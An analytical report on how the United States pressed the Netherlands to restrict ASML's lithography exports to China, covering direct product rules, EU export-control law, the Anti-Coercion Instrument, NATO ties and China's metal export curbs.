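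3. The exporter must know, or have reason to know, that the machine is going to Macau or to a country in a group that includes China and others under an American arms embargo. Shanghai meets this test, and the machine is now subject to American law.
4. A separate provision must require a licence for that equipment and destination. One does.
5. No exemption may apply. But one does apply here, because the rule excuses exporters located in certain named countries, including the Netherlands, unless they have a headquarters or ultimate parent company in China or another country in the same group. ASML can ship without an American licence, though it still needs a Dutch one.

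The third kind of link in the second test makes the rule broad. An immersion machine contains many chips, and one might be an ordinary controller that a Taiwanese fab made with an American deposition tool. That chip creates the link if the tool was essential to its production, which includes testing and packaging. The chip need not be American, advanced or expensive, and the fab need not have used American technology for anything else. From its supply chain data, the Commerce Department concluded that American tools are so common in fabs that it could presume every chip had been made with at least one. It therefore told exporters to treat any chip in a listed machine as a warning sign that the rule applies, which they must resolve before shipping.

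Without the exemption, ASML would have had to apply to Washington for a license to make the sale. According to CSIS, US policy was a presumption of denial for such equipment going to Chinese-owned fabs that made advanced chips.

The second new rule depends on the customer. It covers a much wider range of equipment, including the NXT:1970i and 1980i, when the buyer is a Chinese company that Washington has marked on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exports need special permission. By August 2026 the rule also covered any facility in China that makes advanced logic or DRAM chips, whether or not its owner is on the list. ASML's exemption from this rule is less complete. It covers shipments from the Netherlands, but under the 2024 text ASML would need an American licence to send an NXT:1980i to a marked company from a country outside a group of close American partners.

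| American rule | ASML machines it mainly concerns | American link needed | When no American licence is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General de minimis rule | Any | Controlled US parts above 25% of value | Share is 25% or less |
| Zero threshold, October 2023 | NXT:1970i and 1980i, for advanced fabs | Any controlled US part | Exporting country lists the machine |
| Equipment FDPR, December 2024 | NXT:2000i and later immersion machines | In practice, one chip | Exporter is in a named country, or in one with equivalent controls |
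| Customer FDPR, December 2024 | NXT:1970i and 1980i, among much other equipment | In practice, one chip | Exporter ships from a named country, with some exceptions |

### The exemption as an incentive

The December 2024 rule contains two exemptions, and the Netherlands benefits from the one that does not require countries to match American controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists the 33 countries that qualify, among them the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. The official reason is that their governments belong to multilateral export control groups and have the legal authority to control the equipment. The other exemption, which covers only the rule for destinations, is open to any country that has put equivalent controls in place. Some accounts describe the exemption as a reward for matching American controls, which is therefore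 only partly right.

South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and Malaysia are not on the list of exempt countries, but they can qualify for an exemption by adopting equivalent controls. Their companies need Washington's permission to sell the listed equipment to China until they do, after which the decision on each licence returns to their own governments. Because a sale would need a licence either way, refusing to adopt controls would not save their companies any business and would leave the decision to the Americans. A government that cares about its sovereignty therefore has a reason to adopt controls it might not otherwise have wanted.

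The exception in the October 2023 rule had been the same kind of offer to the Dutch, who accepted it in September 2024. It depends on whether the exporting country puts the machine on its export control list, and it doesn't limit how many licences that country may then grant. The United States therefore gets a matching list, but no guarantee that the ally will refuse any licence.

For the newer machines, the exemption works more as a warning, because the Netherlands would lose it if the Commerce Department deleted its name from a list. The exemption lifts only the requirement for a licence. Under the text of the equipment rule, an NXT:2000i shipped from Veldhoven to Shanghai is still subject to American law. The United States has already claimed the authority to control these exports and chosen not to use it, so it could take control with a short amendment.

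An incentive like this depends on what the ally expects to happen if it refuses. The Dutch knew what to expect for the two older models, because the American controls were already in force, but on servicing Washington had only made a threat.

### The threat of July 2024

On 16 July 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the discussions, that the Biden administration had told allies it was considering the most severe trade restrictions available if their companies kept giving China access to advanced chip technology. According to The Daily Star's *US considers China chip crackdown*, Bloomberg named ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, as companies that could be affected. The measure was the foreign direct product rule. The Taipei Times (2024) linked the threat to ASML's continued servicing of machines that Chinese fabs had bought before the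 restrictions. Washington had been asking the Dutch since April to stop this servicing.

American officials did not make the threat in public. ASML declined to comment, and reporters could not immediately reach the Dutch foreign ministry, according to Business Day's *Dutch firm ASML’s shares fall on geopolitical risk* (2024). Investors reacted at once. On 17 July ASML published better results than analysts had expected, but its shares closed almost 11 percent down in Amsterdam, a loss of nearly 43 billion euros according to AFP's *ASML shares dive amid China jitters* (2024). As another cause, Fortune (2024) pointed to remarks by Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, that cast doubt on America's commitment to defend Taiwan.

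Two weeks later the threat looked much weaker. Unnamed sources told Reuters that a draft of the new rule would exempt Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and more than 30 other countries, according to RTÉ's *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China*. ASML's shares rose 6.5 percent that morning. A US official explained that "effective export controls rely on multilateral buy-in". South Korea later dropped off the list, but the Netherlands and Japan stayed on.

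The administration did not give up the threat altogether. In early September, Fortune (2024) reported that officials were still privately using the rule as leverage while they sought a deal with Japan. But by November the tactic had largely failed. *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (Hawkins, 2024) described it as a hardball negotiating tactic meant to get the allies to impose their own curbs. Tokyo and The Hague saw it as draconian overreach and showed little interest in aligning with an administration about to leave office. The final rule in December exempted both countries.

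The Dutch extended their controls in September 2024, seven weeks after the threat, but this is weak evidence that the threat worked. The order took over controls that Washington was already applying, whereas the threat concerned servicing. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 officials of the new Trump administration were again meeting their Dutch and Japanese counterparts to ask for limits on servicing. In 2026 ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of the bill that would set a deadline for meeting this request, still described servicing as a major gap in the controls.

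### Would Washington have carried it out?

ASML had good reasons to take the threat seriously. The company depends on its sites in San Diego and Wilton, and anything they send to Veldhoven is an export from American soil, so Washington could stop those shipments without claiming authority over foreign goods. ChinaTalk notes that Washington could also fine ASML or seize its American assets if the company broke American law. The Commerce Department would not always need to publish a new rule, because Part 734 allows its officials to notify a single company that a foreign-made item falls under one of the direct product rules and needs a licence. They can do so orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days.

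ASML has shown no sign of wanting to fight American regulators. It obeyed the October 2023 rule, and it follows American law in its hiring too. In a job advertisement for field engineers in China, it warned that the work involved technology controlled under the Export Administration Regulations and that candidates had to be legally allowed to use it.

The harshest penalty, cutting ASML off from American parts, is also the least credible. It would interrupt ASML's production for all its customers, including the factories that make chips for American AI companies. A government that wants more of those chips could hardly keep that up for long. A fine or a refused licence is more plausible, and either might well be enough to persuade a company that wants to stay on good terms with Washington.

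American industry objected most strongly that foreign companies would "design out" American parts, replacing them to escape American law. Many companies raised this in comments on the October 2022 rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had refined the controls to limit the damage, for example with licensing policies that consider how easily a buyer could replace the American item. In 2024 Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the three largest American toolmakers, warned that a direct product rule could lose Washington the cooperation of its allies and encourage companies elsewhere to drop American technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. planning 'draconian' sanctions against China's semiconductor industry*. The three toolmakers had an obvious interest, since customers might drop their technology.

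The strength of the objection depends on which rule Washington uses. Under the 25 percent rule, a company slightly over the limit can escape by replacing a few parts. In the example above, if all $18 million of American parts were controlled, replacing $3 million of them would be enough. A zero threshold requires the company to replace every controlled part. To escape the direct product rule, it would also need chips from fabs that use no American tools, and the Commerce Department presumes there are none. ASML could not have done that in the few years that mattered to the Biden administration. Over a longer period the risk is real, because engineers choosing parts for the next generation of machines can favour suppliers whose parts don't subject the machine to American licensing. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, is already such a supplier for the light source of DUV machines.

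Allied anger was a more immediate problem. The best-known precedent is from 1982, when Ronald Reagan tried to block a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. ChinaTalk recounts that he ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on it, with little consultation. European governments ordered companies to resume, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk thinks the parallel is imperfect because Washington had been negotiating over chip equipment for years, and because the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy supply, whereas sales to China matter mainly to a few companies. It adds that the Netherlands and Japan have tacitly accepted American use of the direct product rule against smuggling through other countries.

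These differences are real, but the last is weaker evidence than it seems. A government that welcomes American help in catching smugglers in a third country can still object when Washington overrules that government's own licensing office. The pipeline case also shows that the pressure falls on the company. Under American regulations, obeying either American or foreign law does not excuse a company from obeying the other. If The Hague, or the EU through its own countermeasures, had ordered ASML to honour its service contracts, the company would have had to break one law or the other.

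Without Dutch help, Washington would also have struggled to stop a shipment, though it could have punished ASML afterward. A machine going from Veldhoven to Shanghai does not pass through American territory, and the customs officers where it leaves are Dutch. The regulations let American officials investigate and demand information abroad, but the officials must act consistently with the host country's laws as far as possible.

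### What Washington needed the Dutch for

The United States could do a lot of damage to Chinese chipmaking by restricting only its own equipment. The October 2022 rules covered 11 types of advanced chipmaking tool for which CSIS found no foreign substitute, and nearly every Chinese fab depends on some American tools. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace this equipment by itself. With Dutch or Japanese help, China might have resumed production in a year or two.

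That help did not exist yet in 2022. For the tools in which American companies led, Dutch and Japanese firms had seen little point in spending billions on research for a small share of the market. An American withdrawal from China would have changed that, because whoever developed a substitute first could have had the Chinese market to itself. CSIS worried more that such firms would then use the Chinese revenue to compete with American companies everywhere else. A direct product rule is poorly suited to preventing this because it works on products that have some link to American technology, and a government that resented the rule could pay its companies to develop products without one. To prevent backfilling over a decade or more, Washington needed allies that did not want their companies to replace American suppliers in China.

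American toolmakers made no advanced lithography machines, so Washington could only restrict the American parts in other countries' machines or claim authority over the machines themselves. The Dutch government could refuse an export licence for the whole machine, which would put it in dispute only with China and ASML. CSIS concluded that the Dutch and Japanese choke points were even stronger than the American ones.

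Washington also depended on people inside the Chinese fabs. One commenter on the October 2022 rules doubted that the US government could control how a machine was used once it was in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to safeguards including the staff that equipment makers usually have on site. For immersion machines, most of those staff work for ASML. They can see whether a fab that claims to make ordinary chips has started making advanced ones, and a complete ban on servicing would remove them.

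Such a ban would also have been the least effective measure for the United States to impose alone. The United States can withhold the lasers made in San Diego, but ChinaTalk points out that Gigaphoton makes lasers too and that a Beijing company, RSLaser, could try to replace them. Most of ASML's field engineers in China are Chinese and could go on repairing the machines for another employer. But they could not easily replace the specialised parts, software and technical help that come from Europe, including the Zeiss optics. Those exports leave from the Netherlands and Germany, and since September 2023 the Dutch government has required licences for those supporting ASML's better immersion machines.

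## Who had the legal power to agree, The Hague or Brussels?

Trade policy belongs to the EU, so a government that wants to change Europe's trade rules normally has to negotiate with the European Commission in Brussels. The United States instead negotiated limits on ASML's exports with the Dutch government, which EU law allowed to agree without approval from the Commission or any other member state. In early 2023 the EU also had no quick way to make the same decision itself.

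### Trade or security?

The EU's treaties give both Brussels and The Hague grounds to claim the power. Articles 3 and 207 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union make trade policy, including policy on exports, an exclusive power of the Union. Under Article 2, member states may legislate on it only if the Union empowers them to, or in order to carry out its laws. But Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security solely to each member state. Article 346 of the first treaty also lets states protect their essential security interests, but only in the trade in arms, munitions and war material, so it gives The Hague little basis for controlling a machine that makes commercial chips.

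In the Werner case in 1995, the EU's Court of Justice held that a restriction on exports is trade policy even if its purpose is security. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) still relies on that ruling. Germany had refused a company a licence to export a furnace to Libya, and the court let Germany's licence requirement stand because the EU's own export rules made an exception for public security. A member state can therefore control dual-use exports for security reasons, but only within the limits set by EU law.

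Governments argued over the same question while negotiating the first common rules between 1992 and 1994, as Bora and Rueda (2025) recount in a policy brief for CSDS, a research centre in Brussels. Today's EU Dual-Use Regulation is a compromise in which the EU keeps a common list of controlled items, called Annex I, and national authorities grant or refuse the licences.

### What a member state can do alone

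The better immersion machines were not on the common list in early 2023. Three articles of the regulation matter most for unlisted items, and EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616* reproduces all three.

Article 4, the catch-all, depends on what the buyer might do with an item. An exporter needs a licence once the national authority has told it that the item may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for missiles that carry them, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts in military goods that were exported illegally. A member state may also pass a law requiring a licence whenever the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use. The EU has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, but it is debatable whether it qualifies, because it is a declaration by heads of government and the regulation counts only embargoes that rest on a formal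 decision or common position.

Article 9 allows controls based on the item itself. For reasons of public security or human rights, a member state may require a licence for any dual-use item that is not on the common list, or ban its export. It does not need approval from the Commission or the other member states, but it must notify them without delay and give precise reasons.

Article 10 lets other member states require their own exporters to get a licence for items on such a national list once the Commission has published it. The member state's authority must first tell the exporter that the items may be intended for uses that raise public security or human rights concerns.

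Other member states have little influence over an individual Dutch licence. If a machine is in another member state when ASML applies, that state has 10 working days to object, and its objection is binding. Otherwise, a state that fears for its essential security can ask the Dutch to refuse or revoke the licence, but this leads only to 10 working days of non-binding talks. Member states can use these procedures only to oppose an export, not to make the Netherlands approve one.

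Dutch power also has limits. The country where an exporter is established issues the licence, so Germany would decide if Zeiss sent optics from there directly to a Chinese fab. The Netherlands can put parts, software and technical knowledge on a national list, but it has less power over repair work. Article 8 allows controls on technical assistance, such as repairs, only where there is a link to the weapons-related and military uses in Article 4, and it exempts the minimum needed to maintain or repair a machine exported under a licence. These limits are awkward for the Dutch government because Washington has asked it to stop all servicing.

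### The forecast and the order

On 1 March 2023, a week before the Dutch announced their planned controls, CSIS predicted that they would use Article 4. The American rules of October 2022 had explained at length that China uses supercomputers with advanced chips to develop nuclear weapons and missiles. CSIS thought this was partly meant to remind the Dutch that they could invoke Article 4's weapons clause. It also saw a domestic advantage, since ministers could act without a vote in parliament, where the coalition's majority was thin. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, also pointed to Article 4, though it cited the 2009 regulation that the current one has replaced. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023) points to Article 9 instead.

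Mayer Brown was right that the order of June 2023 rests on Article 9 of the EU regulation. The order does cite an "Article 4", but it is Article 4 of a Dutch decree on strategic goods. According to the explanatory note in the Staatscourant, that provision uses the freedom that Article 9 gives member states. The note mentions weapons of mass destruction among the possible uses of advanced chips, as evidence that uncontrolled exports endanger public security, which is the test in Article 9.

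CSIS was still right about the practical result, because the minister could issue the order without a vote in parliament. But the choice of article affected what she had to say. Under Article 4, the Dutch would have had to tell ASML that a particular shipment might serve a weapons programme or a military use. Article 9 let them list a type of machine for every destination outside the EU without naming China. The list was also public, and other member states could copy it.

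The same power allowed the Dutch to extend the list in 2024 and 2025. The Dutch orders show that CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary on the MATCH Act, is wrong to assert that the Netherlands cannot control items on its own unless the Wassenaar Arrangement already covers them.

### How Russia's veto reached Brussels

The Dutch would have preferred to add immersion machines to the Wassenaar list. It already covered lithography machines that use light below 193 nanometres, which includes EUV, or that can print features of 45 nanometres or less. The second test uses the Rayleigh formula with k₁ set at 0.35. For an immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35, the result is:

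0.35 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres

Immersion machines therefore fell just outside the Wassenaar controls. The Dutch order caught them by lowering k₁ to 0.25. Changing the Wassenaar formula in the same way would have required the consent of every member, including Russia. Schreinemacher told parliament that this consent was unlikely, in the letter published as the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023).

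When Russia blocked a new control in Wassenaar, it also blocked the usual way of adding that control to the EU's own list. Under Article 17 of the regulation, the Commission can amend that list (Annex I) by itself only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in bodies such as Wassenaar. The Commission admitted in its white paper that, with very limited exceptions, the EU had no legal means of adopting uniform controls independently of these bodies. The Commission could still have proposed new legislation, but that takes much longer.

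| Route in early 2023 | Who had to agree | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar list, then the EU list | All Wassenaar members | Russia could block it |
| EU legislation to amend the list | European Parliament and member states, on a Commission proposal | Full legislative procedure |
| EU sanctions | All member states | Any one government could block it |
| Article 4 catch-all | Dutch authorities | Needs a link to weapons or military use |
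| Article 9 national list | Dutch minister | Covers only exports from the Netherlands |

### How the Commission and other capitals reacted

The Commission supported the American aim. In early 2023, Thierry Breton, then the internal market commissioner, promised Washington Europe's support on technology security. He added that measures should go no further than security required, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU to stand with US*.

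In February 2023, the German Marshall Fund's *Watching China in Europe* reported that the Dutch government had tried without results to persuade Germany and other countries to agree on a joint response to the American controls. Two German companies, Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf, stood to be affected because they supply ASML. An EU official complained to the fund that Germany and France wanted a European way of their own but "cannot say what that is".

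Schreinemacher did not expect many member states to copy the Dutch list, since few have companies that make such equipment and nobody had used Article 10 before. The Commission first published a compilation of national lists in October 2023. According to the white paper, most member states were applying Article 10 or planned to, but by notifying exporters individually rather than publishing a general rule. It is therefore hard to tell which of them would require a licence for the items on the Dutch list. This makes little difference to ASML's machines, which are exported from the Netherlands, but it could matter for parts exported from elsewhere in Europe.

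The white paper, published in January 2024, gave the Dutch order as an example of a wider trend. Spain and Lithuania had also adopted national lists in 2023, and Finland was preparing one. The Commission objected that a member state could adopt a list without consulting anyone, even though the consequences might affect every member state. If China challenged the Dutch order at the World Trade Organization, for instance, the Commission would have to defend it.

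The Commission also feared that companies would avoid a national list by selling to a customer in another member state, who could then export the goods freely. This loophole is narrower than the white paper suggests, because Article 11 lets a member state require a licence for a sale within the EU if the seller or the authority knows that the goods will leave the EU without further processing.

The Commission proposed adding to the common list the items that Russia had blocked, creating a forum of senior officials, and having governments show each other their draft national lists. It also wanted to review the regulation earlier than planned. The member states were unenthusiastic, and in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), ministers stressed that national controls "remain a Member State competence" and said they already had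 a working party for these discussions. They also thought ordinary legislation unsuitable for adding the blocked items, but invited the Commission to study whether Article 17 could be used instead. In April 2025 the Commission issued a recommendation on coordinating national lists, but every step in it is voluntary, as Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes its recommendation on coordination of national export control lists* (2025) noted.

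### What the EU list took over in 2025

Article 17 offered a way around Russia's veto. It refers to commitments that member states have accepted as members of the international regimes, and does not expressly require the whole regime to have agreed. According to the European Commission's explanatory text (2025), the member states informed the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission adopted a new list on 8 September. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers vote, had two months to object, and the list took effect on 15 November. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* confirms that the list includes items that EU members had endorsed without unanimous agreement in the regimes.

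The EU took over only some of the items on the Dutch list. A conversion table in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) shows that immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better moved to the EU list, along with some deposition equipment. The NXT:1970i and 1980i, the measuring tools, the throughput upgrades and the software for DUV masks stayed on the Dutch list. In lithography, the EU adopted the controls the Dutch had set in 2023 but not the broader ones they accepted from Washington in 2024.

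Dutch officials still decide on ASML's licences for both groups of machines. But the Netherlands can no longer end the licence requirement for the better machines by repealing its own order, because that would now take a change to EU law. It could still end the requirement for the two older models this way, though the American zero threshold would then presumably apply to them again.

### Was the Netherlands easier to press alone?

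The Commission argued in its white paper that the lack of a common voice exposes individual member states to "strong geopolitical pressures" and weakens their negotiating position. Allies may want controls that suit their own security interests, while the countries targeted may threaten retaliation. The passage does not name the United States, but Bora and Rueda connect it with the American rule of October 2023, which had overridden the Dutch threshold three months before the white paper.

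The argument is partly right. Washington had to persuade only one government, which could act through a ministerial order, and China knew which country to blame. But Washington did not set out to divide the Europeans, since it had first tried to work through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council.

The contrary view is that Brussels would have been slower to act but harder for Washington to persuade. It would certainly have been slower, since the Dutch took less than six months from announcing their controls to applying them, and the EU took more than two years after that to adopt part of the same list. It would probably also have been harder to persuade, because a joint decision would have exposed every member state's trade to Chinese retaliation. Germany in particular had much to lose in China and far less to gain from protecting ASML's relations with Washington.

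It is less clear that this would have helped the Dutch. The United States could still have used its own rules while the Europeans argued, as it did in October 2023 when it found the Dutch list too short. The Netherlands might then have lost the chance to negotiate its own terms without gaining European support. The EU's main advantage would have been its size, since it could have offered or withheld much more than The Hague. But using that advantage depended on Germany and France being willing to take a risk for a Dutch company, and in 2023 they showed little sign of it.

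The legal study *Reinforcing Europe's Technological Sovereignty Through Trade Measures* sees less difficulty in the division of powers. It treats the Dutch decision as an example of "shared sovereignty", in which the EU and its members can each protect European technology without changing the treaties, provided they coordinate. This is a fair account of the law, but the Dutch had tried to coordinate and found few willing partners. By 2026, with the MATCH Act before Congress, they were again seeking support in Brussels, Berlin and Paris.

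### The blocking statute

The EU has two laws against economic pressure from abroad. The Council of the European Union adopted the older one, the blocking statute (*Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96*, 1996), in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, though the Commission can permit compliance if refusing would do serious damage. Foreign court rulings based on those laws have no effect in the EU, and companies can sue for losses the laws cause.

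The EU's blocking statute applies only to laws listed in its annex, which currently covers American measures on Cuba and Iran, according to the European Commission's *What is the blocking statute?*. ASML therefore does not break the statute by obeying American export rules. The Commission could add those rules to the annex unless the European Parliament or the Council objected. It updated the annex this way in 2018, after the United States decided to restore sanctions on Iran.

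Adding the export rules would put ASML in a worse position, however, because it would have to break either European or American law and cannot easily do without its American sites. The statute would also not oblige the Dutch government to license anything, so it would matter only for a machine whose export The Hague was willing to allow and Washington was not.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The newer law puts the pressure on the foreign government instead. The EU adopted the Anti-Coercion Instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675*, in November 2023, too late for the January understanding or the American rule of October. It defines economic coercion as interfering in the legitimate sovereign choices of the EU or a member state by applying or threatening a measure that affects trade or investment, in order to make the EU or that state adopt, change or drop a particular act.

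The July 2024 threat to use the direct product rule comes close to this definition, since Washington wanted the Dutch government to restrict servicing. The MATCH Act would fit at least as well, because it would set allies a deadline for adopting controls and specify the consequence of missing it. But the Commission and the Council must also consider whether the foreign government has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern and whether it first tried seriously and in good faith to settle the matter. The United States could point to China's military use of advanced chips and to years of talks. The EU could reply that the talks had produced Dutch controls, and that a deadline for more controls goes beyond coordination.

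The Dutch government had also made it hard for itself to ask Brussels to find that Washington had forced the controls on it, because it had told parliament that it adopted them after its own security assessment. This difficulty does not apply to the MATCH Act, which the government openly opposes. The Commission's white paper mentioned the instrument as a defence against countries that retaliate over a member state's export controls, which suggests that the Commission had China in mind.

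The Commission investigates first, normally for no more than four months. The Council then decides by qualified majority, usually within ten weeks, whether there is coercion. A qualified majority is at least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65 percent of the EU's population, as Houthoff's *The EU’s Anti-Coercion Instrument* explains. The Netherlands therefore could not trigger a response alone, and no single government could veto one. After a finding of coercion, the Commission must try to negotiate. If the talks fail, it can adopt countermeasures such as tariffs or limits on access to public contracts, unless a qualified majority of member states votes them down.

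Four months and ten weeks come to about 190 days, whereas the MATCH Act would give allies 150. If the Commission opened an investigation on the day the bill became law and both institutions took all the time they are normally allowed, the American deadline would pass before the EU had decided whether there was coercion. The Commission could start earlier, because the instrument also covers threats. It can prepare countermeasures in advance that take effect on the day the foreign government carries out its threat.

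## How much did NATO ties and China's threats weigh?

EU law left the Dutch government free to decide on ASML's exports, but two much larger countries tried to influence the decision. The United States guarantees Dutch security through NATO, while China is a major trading partner and warned of consequences. There is no public evidence that Washington offered the Netherlands protection in return for export controls, or threatened to withdraw it. The alliance made the Dutch more willing to listen to Washington, and their own intelligence services shared much of its view of China's military aims. In 2023 and 2024, China's warnings affected how ministers presented the controls more than whether they adopted them. After the Nexperia affair of 2025, Dutch ministers had a much clearer idea of the damage Chinese retaliation could do.

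### Was American protection the price?

The Dutch may have accepted export controls in exchange for the American security guarantee. The guarantee may instead have made any Dutch government reluctant to refuse Washington on a security matter, without anyone mentioning it. Or the Dutch may have restricted the machines because they shared the American assessment of China, and would have seen the danger without the guarantee.

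To show that the Dutch restricted ASML's exports in return for American protection, there would have to be a record of someone linking the two. Mike Pompeo came closest in The Hague on 3 June 2019, during the visit on which he urged Mark Rutte to block the EUV sale. According to VOA's *Pompeo Renews Warning to European Allies to Not Use Huawei for 5G* (2019), he appealed to shared security and then asked allies not to "restrict our ability to share sensitive information". Reuters' *Pompeo tells Germany* reported that three days earlier, in Berlin, he had warned that countries using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in their 5G networks could lose access to American intelligence.

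Both remarks were about Huawei, and their reasoning applies to telecoms networks. Secrets sent over a Chinese-built network might leak, but selling a lithography machine to SMIC would not expose American secrets. The Dutch foreign minister, Stef Blok, replied that his government wanted to align its policy with its allies but would make its own security decisions.

When American officials pressed the Dutch over the machine, they appealed to the alliance, but their threat concerned ASML's supplies rather than Dutch defence. CEPA reports that in 2019 a senior American official told the Dutch side that "good allies" did not sell such machines to China. The official added that ASML depended on American components and that Washington had the authority to stop exporting them to the Netherlands.

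Rutte's meeting with Joe Biden in January 2023 is often cited as the moment when the Dutch exchanged export controls for American help. The White House's one-paragraph summary (2023) calls the two countries "strong NATO Allies" and covers Ukraine, supply chains and critical technologies without linking them. Biden's press secretary confirmed only that the chip controls had come up, according to the German broadcaster DW. Rutte also said that the Netherlands was considering sending a Patriot air defence system to Ukraine. The Dutch were therefore offering military help of their own, which makes it harder to see the controls as part of such an exchange.

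CEPA reports that the Dutch economics minister, Micky Adriaansens, said the Netherlands had its own economic interests and wanted the United States to provide something substantial in return for new restrictions. It would have been odd for her to ask for more in public if ministers had seen American protection as what they were getting in return.

The dates give little support to some people's conjecture that Rutte cooperated on export controls to win the American support he needed to become NATO's secretary general in October 2024. He first showed public interest in the job in October 2023, nine months after the understanding with Washington and four months after the order that carried it out. His candidacy did overlap with the cancelled shipments at the end of 2023. But it also overlapped with the American request in April 2024 to stop servicing, and the Dutch published no servicing ban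 in the months before his appointment in June.

### The war in Ukraine

The guarantee more plausibly mattered as a background condition. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Don Graves reportedly asked the Dutch to restrict older DUV machines just over three months later. European governments were then relying heavily on American weapons and intelligence to keep Ukraine in the war. CSIS wrote in early 2023 that Dutch and wider European confidence in the United States was growing, partly because of its response to the invasion, and that wariness of China was growing too. It quoted an op-ed from that February in which Rutte predicted that this would be "the century of democracy and thus the century of America".

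The op-ed shows that Rutte was well disposed towards Washington, but he wrote it after the January understanding, when he had good reason to praise the ally he had just agreed with. The war cannot be the whole explanation either, because the Dutch let the EUV licence lapse in 2019, long before the invasion and under an American president who was often scornful of NATO. Japan, which is not a NATO member, also agreed to similar limits in 2023. The war may help explain why the Dutch accepted a much larger request than the one in 2019.

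The American security guarantee also does little to explain the terms the Netherlands accepted. The country depended on American protection throughout the dispute, yet it agreed to restrict the more advanced immersion machines, resisted a broad ban on DUV machines and did not publish a ban on servicing.

### What the Dutch services thought of China

The Dutch had their own reasons to worry about China. In its annual report on 2022, the civilian intelligence service, AIVD (2023), called China the greatest threat to the country's economic security. According to the report, China's economic goals were closely related to its military goals. It wanted "world-class" armed forces by 2049 at the latest and was looking in the West for the key technologies this required, such as semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. The AIVD warned that Dutch technology designed for peaceful purposes could easily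 be used for repression or war. It listed export controls on dual-use goods among the government's possible responses.

The service published this report on 17 April 2023, five weeks after Liesje Schreinemacher announced the controls on immersion machines, but it describes investigations from 2022. The service's director, Erik Akerboom, said that the Chinese tried "every day" to steal Dutch technology, according to the Associated Press (2023).

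The military intelligence service, the MIVD, was more specific about chips. Its then director, Jan Swillens, claimed that students from China who come to study advanced chips "go straight into the arms industry" once they return home, according to Ad Valvas, an Amsterdam university newspaper. In its April 2024 report, the MIVD wrote that Chinese spies had targeted the Dutch semiconductor, aerospace and maritime industries to strengthen China's armed forces, Reuters reported. According to a passage quoted by Asia Financial, China needed advanced technology it did not yet fully possess and sought it through research and investment as well as espionage. Two months earlier, the Dutch services had publicly blamed the Chinese state for cyber espionage for the first time, after hackers got into a Dutch military network.

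These concerns have lasted. Tom's Hardware reports that a 2026 study by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, written for a body funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, rated the chip industry at very high risk of Chinese interference. The study rated the risk higher than in the maritime and aerospace sectors and cited years of espionage against ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP.

The services therefore agreed with Washington that China wanted Dutch chip technology partly for military purposes. However, most of their public warnings concern theft, which export licences do not prevent. The risk of military use is the justification for refusing an open sale, but none of these reports estimates how much an immersion machine would add to Chinese military power. The Dutch assessment was also not fully independent of the American one, since the services had worked closely with the CIA and the NSA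 for decades, and Rutte had seen a classified American report on the subject in 2019.

The AIVD had been warning for years that China was eroding the earning power of Dutch companies through espionage, covert investments and illegal exports (AIVD, 2024), but the government left immersion machines unrestricted until Washington asked. The shared assessment of China probably made the American request look reasonable to ministers, but it didn't lead them to act on their own. In January 2025, Prime Minister Dick Schoof told an interviewer that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", but that the two countries "are aligned" on China, according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025).

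The war in Ukraine gradually linked concerns about Russia with concerns about China. Chinese companies were supplying Russia's war industry with dual-use goods, including drones, which AIVD (2025) judged had made China "a direct player" in Europe's security. This gave Dutch ministers who worried mainly about Russia a reason to care about Chinese industry too.

But agreement about espionage and weapons does not extend to everything Washington wants. Reiners (*New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, 2026) argues that European capitals have no interest in undermining China's AI sector, and that the EU benefits when Chinese models compete with American laboratories' closed models. The AIVD describes Chinese technological ambitions as a threat to Western companies' ability to innovate and earn money. That gives the Dutch a reason to protect their own technology, but a weaker reason to hold back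 a Chinese industry to preserve an American lead.

### China's warnings and the metals

China objected at every stage but was vague at first about what it would do. In March 2023, after Schreinemacher announced the controls, China's ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, told a Dutch newspaper that there would be consequences but did not name any. A year later, Xi Jinping told Rutte in Beijing that no force could stop China's technological progress.

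China took its first concrete measure on 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch order appeared. Its commerce ministry announced that from 1 August exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, fibre optics and infrared equipment. China produces nearly all the world's primary gallium. The ministry said the measure was not aimed at any country. Like the Dutch order, it applied to a list of goods and left officials to judge each application. Exports stopped almost completely in August while companies waited for licences, then partly recovered.

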